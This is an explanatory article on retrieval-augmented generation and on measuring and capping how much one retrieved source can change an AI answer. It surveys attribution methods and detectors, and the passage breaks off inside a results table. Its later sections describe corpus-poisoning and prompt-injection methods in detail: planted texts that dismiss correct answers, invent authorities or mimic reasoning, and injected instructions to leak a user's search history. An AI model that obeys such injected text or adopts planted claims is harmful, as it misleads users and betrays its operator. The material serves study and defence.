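# Limiting how much a single retrieved source can change an AI system's answer

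## How AI systems answer from retrieved text

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which software fetches relevant texts and adds them to the input of a language model, which writes the answer. Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), ChatGPT's search function and Perplexity all use it, as do many assistants that companies run over their own documents. RAG gives a model access to facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data. It also lets whoever wrote the fetched texts influence the answer, and sometimes a single text determines it. Researchers have measured how much one text can change an answer and have proposed ways to limit that change, including filters, voting schemes and reliability weights.

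The best-known example dates from May 2024, shortly after Google brought AI Overviews to all its US users. When someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza", the overview suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the advice to a comment by one Reddit user. Landymore's *The Reason That Google’s AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza* reported that the comment was 11 years old and almost certainly a joke, and that it had eight upvotes in an obscure thread titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily". The top comment in that thread sensibly said the cook had used too much sauce.

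Landymore blamed companies for training their models on as much scraped text as they can get, and pointed to Google's $60 million deal for Reddit posts. Google's blog post *AI Overviews* gave a different explanation. It said that the overviews depend on the ranking systems of ordinary search and show only information backed up by top web results, some of which had been sarcastic forum posts. Google responded by restricting user-generated content, meaning text that members of the public can post or edit, in answers where it could mislead. Later events support Google's explanation. Within weeks, 9to5Google reported, AI Overviews were repeating the glue advice based on news articles about the original mistake. The model is very unlikely to have learned such recent articles in training.

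Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, likened the episode to an older prank that made George W. Bush's official biography the top Google result for "miserable failure" in 2005. But a search engine shows the page a claim comes from, so the reader can judge its author. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain observed in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that people who get an AI answer click through less and take the information at face value.

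### From question to cited answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from a source to a finished answer into six stages. Google has not published what happened at each stage in the pizza case, but the query can still show how such a system works.

Before anyone asks a question, a crawler collects pages, and software cuts them into passages, often about a paragraph long, and stores them in an index for fast lookup. A page outside the index cannot contribute to an answer. Google tells website owners that its AI features show only pages that its search engine has indexed and could display with a snippet, the short extract under a search result.

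The system usually rewrites a user's question before searching. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about cancer drugs that target a molecule named CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then send a narrower one after seeing the results. Google's systems send several related queries at once, a technique called "query fan-out". For example, a question about a weedy lawn might also trigger searches for herbicides, chemical-free weeding and prevention.

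The retriever then looks for passages that match the query. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, typically giving rare words more weight. It is fast and exact but handles synonyms poorly. For example, the title of the Reddit thread shares "cheese" and "pizza" with the query but has nothing that matches "sticking". Embedding search addresses this by using a neural network to turn the query and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The network has learned to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so "slides off" should be close to "not sticking". The retriever returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Many systems combine the two methods.

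A ranking step orders the candidates. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reranker at this point, which scores each candidate again for relevance and credibility. The system keeps the k highest-ranked passages, the top-k, and drops the rest. Because the cut is relative, the top-k will consist of whatever exists on a subject, even if none of it is sensible. That accounts for another odd result of May 2024, an overview that treated "How many rocks should I eat?" as a serious question. Google blamed a "data void". Almost no one had asked the question before, and one of the few pages that dealt with it was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website.

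Finally, the system adds the top-k passages to the question, and the model writes an answer with links to its sources. The links don't always show which sources shaped the answer. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which about one in nine claims in AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. Answers can also cite a source without using its details. Liu and colleagues put distinctive details into posts about an invented product and then questioned AI search platforms about it. Once a platform had begun to cite the posts, 36 percent of answers cited them, but fewer than 5 percent contained any of the details.

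### Who can add a text, and how soon it counts

How easily someone can plant a text depends on where the passages come from. A closed collection might hold a company's manuals, contracts and support records in a database that the company controls. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, write that the operator of such a collection typically knows the sources in advance, few people have write access, and a question usually triggers one retrieval. A new document can affect answers only after the operator next updates the index. Corpus poisoning means adding or editing texts in a searchable collection to obtain a chosen answer. In a closed collection, it would require an insider, a stolen account or a careless import. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier attack studies for assuming write access. This criticism is fair for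 curated databases but weaker for an assistant that indexes shared folders, since anyone who can save a file there can write to the collection.

In the simplest form of web search, the system runs one search and answers from the results. Anyone who can publish a page that the search engine indexes can contribute to those results. Google says crawling a new or changed page can take from a few days to a few weeks. The page then has to rank well, which is hard enough to support a search-optimisation industry that Zhang and colleagues estimate at more than $80 billion a year.

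Liu and colleagues measured how easily people can get text cited by AI search platforms by posting on sites the platforms already cite. Of the ten domains each platform cited most, six to ten let ordinary users publish. The researchers also tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites, and the barriers to both were low or medium at 15 of them. In April 2026, they placed articles about an invented concept on nine sites and questioned ten AI search platforms every day. Eight platforms cited the articles within a week. The Chinese assistant Doubao did so on the first day, and ChatGPT between the third and fifth days. In a separate trial, the researchers paid a marketing firm $14 to publish posts about a made-up research topic, and Doubao cited one within an hour of delivery.

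The invented concept was an easy case, because no other page on the web mentioned it. On an opinion topic that people had already discussed at length, only three of the ten platforms cited the researchers' posts. The choice of site also mattered. In a test with obscure local topics, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site drew no citations in a week. Texts also took longer to disappear from answers than to appear in them. After the researchers deleted their articles on day 11, Doubao kept citing the missing pages about the invented concept until the measurements ended on day 15.

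Deep-research agents break a question into many searches, use the results to search again, and write a long report with citations. OpenAI describes its version as drawing on hundreds of online sources. To get text to such an agent, a person may only need to comment on a popular Reddit thread or edit a Wikipedia article, because the page already ranks well. If the agent opens the live page, a comment can affect the report minutes after it is posted. If the agent uses only the snippets on the results page, the comment has no effect until the search engine crawls the thread again. Zhang and colleagues found that differently worded questions on a topic often lead agents back to the same few editable pages, so running many searches may not dilute the influence of any one page. Ordinary AI search is also moving toward multiple searches, with ChatGPT's follow-up queries and Google's fan-out, so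 calling it "single-step" is already something of a simplification.

### Why one passage can change the whole answer

In all these settings ordinary RAG handles the fetched text in the same way. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, write the operation as

r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ)

Here i is the operator's instruction (say, to answer from the passages), q is the question, p₁ to pₖ are the top-k passages and r is the response. The sign ⊕ means only that one text follows another, so the model receives a single long string. It then writes the response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and computes the probability of each token from everything that comes before it:

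P(r) = ∏ₜ P(rₜ | i, q, p₁, …, pₖ, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

All k passages appear in every factor of this product, so any one of them can affect every word of the output. A passage can also affect later words through earlier ones. For example, if it leads the model to begin an answer with the wrong name, the rest of the answer depends on that name.

Suppose a system is asked which mountain is the highest, and nine of the ten passages it retrieves name Everest. It could give the model each passage separately and average the ten probabilities for "Everest", which is roughly how several defences work. Changing one passage could then move the average by at most a tenth, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. If the system instead joins the passages into one input, the probability of "Everest" depends on the whole string, and this limit no longer applies. One hostile passage, meaning a passage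 whose content an attacker controls, may leave the probability unchanged or reduce it almost to zero. It can also change how the model interprets the other nine, for instance by describing them as out of date. The calculation also has no separate term for who wrote each passage, so unless the operator adds labels, a Reddit joke and a manufacturer's manual enter the input in the same way.

A model's training partly protects it, because what it learned may outweigh a false passage, such as one that lists Mount Fuji as taller than Everest. The strength of this tendency varies with the model, the question and the wording of the passage. Nobody can predict from the design of ordinary RAG how a model will respond to an untested passage. Xiang and colleagues focus on the case where one passage in ten is bad, which they consider realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control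 every top-ranked site. They report attacks on ordinary RAG that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

### False evidence and injected instructions

Xiang and colleagues consider attackers who use two kinds of text. False evidence makes an untrue claim, such as that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain. Injected instructions tell the model to do something, such as disregard its operator and send the user's search history to a stranger. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Both attacks exploit the fact that the model receives its instructions and the retrieved text as a single input, with no hard boundary between what it should follow and what it should only evaluate as evidence.

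Xu and colleagues classify attacks by when the attacker first acts. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 42 deal mainly with planting material before retrieval and only one with exploiting the model's input after retrieval. The count understates the work on injected instructions, because a paper about planting a file full of commands counts as planting.

Instructions and evidence in retrieved text call for different remedies. An assistant has no reason to follow instructions from a web page, so its designers can aim to block them all, and a detector can search for text that addresses the model. Designers can't block all evidence, because retrieval exists so that pages can change the answer, and a false statement in fluent prose looks much like a true one. The posts that Liu and colleagues wrote had the subheadings, statistics and quotations of a normal article and contained no commands.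 The glue comment was a joke for other Reddit users, not an attack.

Some texts are hard to classify as either commands to the model or ordinary content. In a simulation that didn't alter the live web, Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to the search snippet of a Reddit post about food in Austin, Texas. The sentence was an imperative addressed to diners, urging them to choose an invented Mexican restaurant. The agent's report described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page. A filter for commands to the model could easily have missed the sentence because it read like an ordinary restaurant tip. To contain such text, a designer has to limit how much any one source can affect the answer, whatever its wording.

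## What it means for one source to sway an answer

In an invented example, a shopper asks an AI search system to recommend headphones. A researcher repeats the question many times, because language models choose words partly at random and can answer differently on each run. The system names a product called the Halden in 2 percent of runs when a certain review page is missing from its index, and in 40 percent when the page is included. The page therefore raises the rate at which the system names the Halden by 38 percentage points.

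Source influence is the change in the probabilities of a system's possible answers when someone adds, removes or rewrites one source and everything else stays the same. A gain for one answer is a loss for others, so a single number has to cover them all:

influence of s = ½ × Σₐ | P(a with s) − P(a without s) |

Here s is the source, and the sum runs over every possible answer a. Suppose the page raises the Halden from 2 to 40 percent while two rivals fall from 60 to 35 and from 38 to 25. The changes are 38, 25 and 13 points, which add up to 76, so the influence is half of that, or 38 points. The influence is 0 if the source makes no difference and 100 points if the system now gives only answers that it never gave before.

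To apply this definition, a researcher has to group long answers by what they claim, such as which product they name first, because long answers almost never repeat word for word. Keeping everything else the same is also difficult. Removing the page from the index moves the next page in the ranking into the top-k, while removing only its passage from the model's input makes the input shorter. *AttnTrace* (2025), a study of how to trace an answer to the texts behind it, kept the length fixed by removing one clean text for every hostile text it added.

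The order of the passages can also matter. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) gave two small commercial models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. OpenAI's model cited the same source in 60 percent of answers when it came first and 43 percent when it came last. The order hardly affected citations by Google's model. An experimenter who always puts the new page first could mistake the effect of its position for the effect of its text. Results also vary by chance. With 100 runs in each condition, the Halden's 38-point difference would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and detecting an effect of two or three points could take thousands of runs.

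### Average and worst-case influence

The 38 points describe the review page as it stands. Average influence is the effect of a source with its present text, averaged over runs and over the questions people ask. It would be a sensible basis for deciding how much to pay a publisher, but it is a poor guide to security, partly because an average can hide a concentrated effect. The Reddit comment about glue presumably had a large influence on one Google search and none on nearly all the others. The average also reflects only the present text, which the page's owner can change at any time.

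Worst-case influence is the largest change anyone could cause by rewriting the source in any way:

worst case for s = maxₓ ½ × Σₐ | P(a with s) − P(a with x in place of s) |

Here x ranges over every text that could replace the source. An influence cap limits this maximum to a stated number. Under a cap of 10 points, no replacement text could move the answer by more than 10 points, even if it contained a lie or an instruction to the model. A low average influence doesn't give this protection, because a specification sheet might move the answer by 1 point today while a hostile passage in its place might move it by 90.

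Testing alone can't establish a cap. Each rewritten version that someone tries shows only that the worst case is at least that bad, and the next version may do more damage. Small edits can have surprisingly large effects. Chen and Koudas assigned brand names at random to fixed product profiles and told the model that the names carried no information. The same profile still reached the OpenAI model's top three in 80 percent of answers under one name and 39 percent under another. (The rival products' names changed as well, so the 41 points don't all belong to one text.)

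A cap has to come from the structure of the calculation. Averaging over separately read passages, as in the earlier Everest example, limits each passage's influence however it is worded, so nobody needs to test the limit. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's record can change a published statistic, relies on the same kind of worst-case reasoning.

### The breakdown point

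Statisticians faced a similar problem with faulty measurements. Suppose nine of the ten thermometers in a room read 20 degrees and the tenth reads 1,000. The mean is (9 × 20 + 1,000) / 10 = 118 degrees. The median, the midpoint of the sorted readings, is 20. If the broken thermometer read a million, the mean would rise to 100,018 and the median would still be 20.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the readings that someone has to corrupt to push the result arbitrarily far from where it was. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to work by Hampel in 1968 and 1971, and the version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. In the notation of *Breakdown and Groups*, slightly simplified, it is

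breakdown point = (1/n) × min { k : altering k of the n readings can move the result without limit }

For the mean of ten thermometers, k is 1 and the breakdown point is 1/10. For the median, k is 5. Four false readings leave both middle values at 20, but a fifth changes one of them.

A probability stays between 0 and 1, so it can't move without limit. For an AI system, the natural equivalent is the number of passages someone has to rewrite to change the answer. Ordinary RAG can change its answer when just one of ten passages is rewritten. If all ten passages name Everest, a majority vote keeps that answer until at least five are rewritten.

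A cap doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same, because that also depends on how close the leading answers' scores were. With ten passages in the averaging system, one hostile passage can lower Everest's score from 0.9 to no less than 0.8, so Everest remains the answer. If Everest starts at 0.55 and K2 at 0.45, the same passage can change the answer to K2.

### Exposure and uptake

To have a direct effect, a page must first reach the model, and the model must then adopt what it claims. Exposure is the share of runs in which the system retrieves a source and passes it to the model. Uptake is the share of those runs in which the answer adopts the source's claim. Multiplying the two gives the share of all runs in which both things happen. Some of those answers would have made the claim anyway, so the influence on that claim is roughly

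influence ≈ exposure × (uptake − baseline)

where the baseline is how often the claim appears without the source. Suppose the system retrieves the headphone review in half of its runs and names the Halden in 78 percent of those. Then 0.5 × (0.78 − 0.02) = 0.38, the original 38 points. The page's influence is 76 points when it reaches the model, and the other half of the runs dilute it.

Most attack studies report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. That rate includes wrong answers the system would have given without the attack, so readers need a baseline to interpret it. The rate is also higher when experimenters put the hostile passage directly into the model's input, which sets exposure to 100 percent.

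Some defences reduce exposure, such as Google's restriction on user-generated content, access controls on a company's documents, and filters that discard suspicious passages before the model processes them. Others reduce uptake, such as training a model to treat retrieved text sceptically or counting each passage as a separate vote. Because the two factors multiply, halving either one halves the effect. But a filter that blocks 95 percent of hostile passages leaves the other 5 percent with their full uptake, so a cap that covers every page a system might retrieve has to act on uptake.

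For ordinary publishers, exposure seems to be the bigger obstacle. Chen and Koudas put 651 questions about US home internet to the model behind ChatGPT, using a programming interface that reveals its searches. The model consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 cited links were among the results of its own searches. It cited 44 percent of the pages ranked first in its searches and 3.5 percent of those ranked 11 to 20. Among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32 percent of the variation in citations, while the pages' content and layout explained 2.8 percent. However, citation is only a rough measure of uptake.

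Exposure and uptake can also affect each other. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found settings in which the right passage reached the model more often but the answers got worse, possibly because the extra passages competed with it. Chen and Koudas observed that ChatGPT's model often searches again for vendors it found in the first results, so a page that introduces a vendor can change which other pages the model reads. Simply multiplying exposure by uptake doesn't capture that effect.

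### Citations, relevance and volatility

Citations are the only trace of a source that most users see, but *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it an unverified assumption that a cited document had any causal effect on the sentence that cites it. A model may write an answer it learned in training and then attach a passage that fits. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) points out that such a citation is correct but unfaithful.

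Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested how often models answer from memory instead of from the retrieved passages. They took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both an answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that reported the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on memory. Across six open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of those claims still carried a citation, even though the edited passages contradicted them.

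These rates depend on how the passages are edited. For one mid-sized model, the rate was 4.6 percent when dates were shifted by two to five years and 16.3 percent when they were shifted by 120 to 200 years. The model evidently resisted implausible values more often, so uptake depends partly on how believable a false passage is. Abbas and colleagues also found that an early version of their test had roughly doubled the rates, because it changed only the bodies of the passages and left the true values in the titles. Software that checks whether the passages support a claim did no better than chance at spotting the claims that came from memory.

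Influence without a citation is harder to document. A review might lead a model to leave out a rival product, while the answer links only to the recommended product's website. Chen and Koudas found that in 46 percent of cases where ChatGPT's model named a brand that the question hadn't mentioned, no cited page named that brand. They attribute this to the model's memory. That is probably right for famous brands, but uncited pages that the model read could explain some cases.

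A page's relevance is how well it matches the question, which is different from how much it changes the answer. If nine retrieved pages already name Everest as the highest mountain, a tenth that does the same is relevant but changes nothing. A page that matches the question poorly can still have a large effect if it contains an injected instruction.

Volatility is the change in answers or cited sources when someone asks the same question again. A volatile system can give two different answers from identical pages, so comparing one answer before an edit with one after it gives little evidence of the edit's effect. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect of the edit with the effect of repeating the question, especially when they test deployed products. Chen and Koudas did this when they hid and then revealed the brand names in product descriptions. Revealing the names changed the products'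 top-three rates 2.1 times as much as repeating the question did for OpenAI's model, and 3.3 times as much for Google's.

### How researchers measure influence

The simplest method is leave-one-out removal. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, write the score of passage i as

scoreᵢ = P(r | all passages) − P(r | all passages except i)

where r is the answer that the system originally gave. Ten passages require eleven calculations. The method follows the definition of influence closely, although it tracks the probability of one answer instead of all of them. Its weakness is that it tests each passage only in the company of all the others.

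Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, address that weakness. If passages are added one at a time, a passage's Shapley value is how much it raises the probability of the answer when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists the properties that make this attractive for dividing credit. The values add up to the total effect of all the passages. Passages that always contribute equally get equal values, and a passage that never contributes gets zero. If the quantity being explained is a sum of parts, a passage's value is the sum of its values for those parts. The Shapley value is the only rule with all of these properties.

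An exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it needs the model's output for every subset of the passages, which means 1,024 subsets for ten passages and more than a quadrillion for fifty. Researchers usually sample random orders instead. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that one step in its approximation assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

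Patel and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by having a language model split the finished answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. The rest is quick arithmetic. The method used less than 6 percent of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed. Its top sources had a Jaccard overlap above 0.85 with the sources human annotators had marked as relevant. (Jaccard overlap is the number of items two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either.) But the method measures support, and as Abbas and colleagues show, a passage can support a claim without having produced it. The method could therefore be reasonable for paying publishers but unreliable for finding out what caused a bad answer.

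Token-level attribution looks inside the model. It uses the gradient, which measures how sharply the probability of some target text y would change if the vector for one input token xᵢ shifted slightly:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x) ‖

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that is based on this formula and runs before the system writes an answer. For each retrieved document, TRACE finds the five tokens that most affect the probability of a stock opening, "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, joins neighbouring tokens into phrases, and keeps the phrases that recur in several documents. It then repeats the calculation with each of these phrases as the target text. If influential tokens again recur across documents, TRACE flags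 the whole set as poisoned.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six small open models and three sets of questions. For each question, an existing attack supplied five hostile documents, and the system retrieved five documents. With sensitive settings, TRACE caught more than 90 percent of the attacks for nearly all the models. With strict settings, it raised false alarms on fewer than 10 percent of clean questions, but these two results did not occur together. A compromise setting, tested on three of the models, caught about 88 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on about 13 percent of clean questions. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, that setting would raise roughly 150 false alarms for every attack caught. The researchers therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen and not as an automatic blocker.

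TRACE can also mistake honest agreement for an attack. Its false-alarm rate was 39 percent on 17 clean sets in which at least three documents supported the correct answer. Because it depends on recurrence, it doesn't cover attacks that use a single planted document. A more basic limitation of using gradients to measure influence is that they describe the effect of a tiny change to a token, which may be quite different from the effect of deleting or rewriting a whole page.

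### Two identical false pages

Suppose two identical pages both claim that the Halden won a safety award that doesn't exist. A system makes this claim in 2 percent of runs without the pages, and in 90 percent with either page or both. Removing one page while the other remains changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each page a score of zero, even though together they raise the rate by 88 percentage points.

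By contrast, some answers need both pages. Wang and colleagues give the example of one text that says Alice is taller than Bob and another that says Bob is taller than Charlie. Only the two together show that Alice is taller than Charlie. If the probability of that answer is again 2 percent without the pair and 90 percent with it, the scores in points are as follows.

| Measure | Two identical pages | Two pages that work only together |
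|---|---|---|
| Remove one page (leave-one-out) | 0 each | 88 each |
| Add one page to an input with neither | 88 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 44 each | 44 each |
| Remove both pages | 88 in total | 88 in total |

The Shapley value detects the pages in both cases but doesn't distinguish between the cases. When the pages are identical, whichever arrives first adds 88 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 44. Complementary pages also score 44 each. Someone cleaning up after an attack would need to know which case they had, because deleting one page removes the false answer only if the two are complementary. TRACE would probably miss both pages, since its main settings require a phrase to recur in at least three documents.

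Wang and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. For each question, they retrieved 50 texts, including five planted false ones that were each generally sufficient to produce the wrong answer. Each method then had to pick out the planted texts. On one set of questions, 24 percent of the texts that leave-one-out selected were planted, compared with 82 percent for sampled Shapley values. A gradient method reached 11 percent, about the same as random guessing, though it reached 33 percent on another set. Testing each text alone reached 87 percent and took about 2 seconds per question, compared with 152 for Shapley. That method suits this attack but would fail on the Alice and Charlie example.

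Duplicates are also common where nobody is attacking. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long reports that give the same figure in more than one place, such as a chart and a sentence. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and covered up the evidence listed by the benchmark. Between 76 and 94 percent of the answers stayed correct. When they covered every known copy of the fact, only 20 to 53 percent did. For 41 to 56 percent of the answers, removing one copy wrongly suggested that the model didn't need the fact, as removing every copy showed. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was large in all four.

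A model's memory can act as another copy of a fact, and deleting text from the input doesn't remove it. That may be part of why, in tests by Abbas and colleagues, leave-one-out did little better than chance at separating claims that came from memory from claims that came from the passages. Yuan and colleagues also point out that when two places state the same fact, no removal test can show which one the model used, whether it covers one or both.

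For limiting influence, the combined effect of the copies matters more than which copy the model read. The same definition applies to a group of sources if we remove or rewrite them all at once and compare the probabilities. Caps on single passages add up, so if no passage can move the answer by more than 10 percentage points, whatever the other passages contain, two copies of a false page can move it by up to 20 points, and ten copies can replace it entirely. The protection therefore depends on whether the system counts the copies as one source.

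## Experiments that plant one text in a document collection

Planting ten copies of a false text takes more work than planting one and is easier to notice, so security researchers have asked how few texts an attacker needs. In 2024 attacks usually needed about five texts per question, but by 2025 one was enough, at least in the laboratory.

In these experiments, researchers choose questions with short factual answers and pick a wrong answer to each. They add texts that support the wrong answers to a public document collection, then put the questions to a RAG system. Most studies use three sets of questions: Natural Questions (real Google searches), MS MARCO (real Bing searches) and HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one article). The full document collections for these sets hold 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. A study usually tests 100 questions from each set, so an attack success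 rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

### Two conditions for a planted text

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text has to meet. In slightly adapted notation, they are

retrieval: p ∈ top-k(q, D + p)

generation: LLM(q, top-k(q, D + p)) = a*

Here D is the collection, p the planted text, q the question and a* the attacker's answer. The first condition determines whether the model sees the planted text, which must match the question better than all but k − 1 of the genuine texts. The matching score doesn't depend on whether the text is true. The second condition is that the model follows the planted text despite the other passages and what it learned in training.

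Zou and colleagues aimed for an easier version of the second condition, in which the model gives the false answer when the planted text is the only passage it receives. They expected such a text to work alongside other passages too, though this is not guaranteed.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question matches it perfectly but gives the model no answer to adopt. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one to match the question and one to support the false answer, and compared these texts with ones that had only one part. On Natural Questions, texts that only matched the question filled every retrieved place but produced the false answer 3 percent of the time. Texts that only made the false claim filled about half the places and produced the false answer 69 percent of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the false claim alone filled nearly every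 place and produced the false answer to every question. An ordinary false article can evidently meet both conditions without being written to match a search.

### From five texts to one

For each test question, Zou and colleagues planted five texts supporting a false answer in the collection of a system that retrieved five texts. The attacker couldn't see the collection or query the model, and in the harder of two settings didn't know which retriever the system used. In that setting, eight models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, still gave the false answer 88 to 99 percent of the time. The attack did about as well against a larger collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. But the planted texts usually took nearly all five places, so the model saw little or no evidence for the right answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily an attacker can take over the retrieved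 set than of how a single false text fares against true ones.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested that directly. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, its success rate ranged from 52 to 83 percent across three question sets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Their own single-text attack, CorruptRAG, reached 84 to 98 percent on the same models and questions. Both attacks' texts reached the model almost every time, so the difference came from how often the models gave the planted answer. CorruptRAG's text describes the correct answer as an old error that newer information has corrected. The attacker needs to know the question and its correct answer, but needs no access to the collection, the retriever or the model. The simpler of CorruptRAG's two versions has a narrow effect. After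 a planted text gave the wrong century as the answer to "What century do we live in?", the system could still answer a related yes-or-no question correctly. In the second version, a language model rewrites the text as more general false knowledge.

AuthChain, an attack that Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented in *One Shot Dominance*, plants a text that covers every element of the question in one connected account and credits the false answer to a suitable institution, with a recent date. In tests on the full collections, without access to the retriever or the model, it succeeded 74 to 90 percent of the time on six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. When three rounds of related dialogue came before the question, success on GPT-3.5 fell from 90 to 61 percent on HotpotQA and from 74 percent to between 54 and 57 percent on the other two datasets. The reported success rates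 may be slightly too high, because the scoring counts any response that contains the false answer. When Zou and colleagues checked the same scoring method against human judgments, most rates were close, but one was 8 points too high.

Neither attack uses feedback from the target system. In *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can question the system, see its reasoning, answer and retrieved documents, and revise the planted text up to three times. The targets were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, all reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The planted document imitates those steps and leads them to the false answer. First drafts succeeded 21 to 47 percent of the time and revised ones 52 to 80 percent. (One of the revised rates, 59 percent for GLM-4.5 on MS MARCO, doesn't match the study's figures for exposure and uptake, which multiply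 to 52 percent.) For DeepSeek-R1 on Natural Questions, revision raised exposure from 91 to 99 percent and uptake from 31 to 67 percent, so the attacker mainly learned what this model would accept. Much of that knowledge didn't carry over to other models. When the researchers used documents written for one model against another, success fell in 15 of 18 cases. An attacker would presumably also learn less from a product that hides its reasoning.

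The evidence for the most recent of these attacks, from September 2026, is weaker. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a text that acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it and lists authorities who supposedly agree. The attacker knows the question but doesn't use the target system while writing. On four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the attack succeeded 86 to 91 percent of the time on Natural Questions, 74 to 80 percent on HotpotQA and 61 to 63 percent on MS MARCO.

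These systems searched only part of each collection. For Natural Questions, the index held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, one per question, so almost half of the passages the retriever could find were false. The study's retrieval measure counts a hit when any planted text is retrieved, even one written for a different question. By that measure, a planted text reached the model for every Natural Questions item, but not necessarily the one written for that question. Planted texts filled 47 percent of the retrieved places. A question's own planted text can fill only one place in five, so most of the planted texts the model saw were written for other questions. They probably did little to support the false answer, but they took places that genuine passages might have filled.

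The MS MARCO index was larger, with 9,139 genuine passages, and a planted text of any kind reached the model for only 66 percent of questions. The success rate was close to that maximum, so the main obstacle seems to have been getting a planted text to the model. Lu and colleagues ran each test once. Their main result for Llama 3 on Natural Questions is 88 percent, but a later comparison of retrievers, with what appear to be the same settings, gives 71 percent. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack, which was at most 11 points in any of their comparisons.

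A planted item can also be an image. Some systems store each page of a PDF as an image, which preserves charts and tables, and use a vision-language model to read the pages they retrieve. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the pixels of one page image so that the system would both retrieve it and give a chosen reply. They used collections of 1,000 and 1,538 page images and three vision-language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. An attacker with full access to the models could use one image to change the answers to chosen questions or to spoil the answers to questions in general. Without that access, some attacks on chosen questions still worked, but the system resisted attempts to spoil answers in general. The system retrieved only one page by default, so when the planted image ranked first, the model received no other page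 to contradict it.

### Why one text can outweigh several

Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined the five passages that a clean system retrieved for each of 50 Natural Questions items, and for most questions fewer than three were relevant. The rest may be on the same subject without answering the question. A planted text that gives a clear answer may therefore compete with only one or two others, rather than four.

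Correct evidence can also be split across documents. To answer where a film's director was born, for example, a model may have to combine one article that names the director with another that gives the birthplace. A planted text can give the film, the director and a false birthplace in two sentences. Chang and colleagues designed AuthChain partly to exploit this difference, and its success rates were highest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts in this way.

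The planted text can also include a claim that the other passages are wrong, because ordinary RAG gives the model all the passages as one input. Genuine passages rarely include similar warnings about the planted text, since an encyclopedia article about Everest has no reason to rebut a future claim about Mount Fuji. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded 52 percent of the time, while the simpler version of CorruptRAG, which dismisses the correct answer, succeeded 89 percent of the time.

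Correct passages help when there are enough of them and the false text has no added claims of authority. Chang and colleagues took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, created false documents by changing the correct answer in genuine ones, and mixed in a growing share of correct documents. In a second version, AuthChain added claims of authority to the false documents. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

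| Model and type of false document | Half of documents correct | Two-thirds correct | Three-quarters correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 37.6 | 14.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-3.5, with authority claims | 71.7 | 52.1 | 47.0 |
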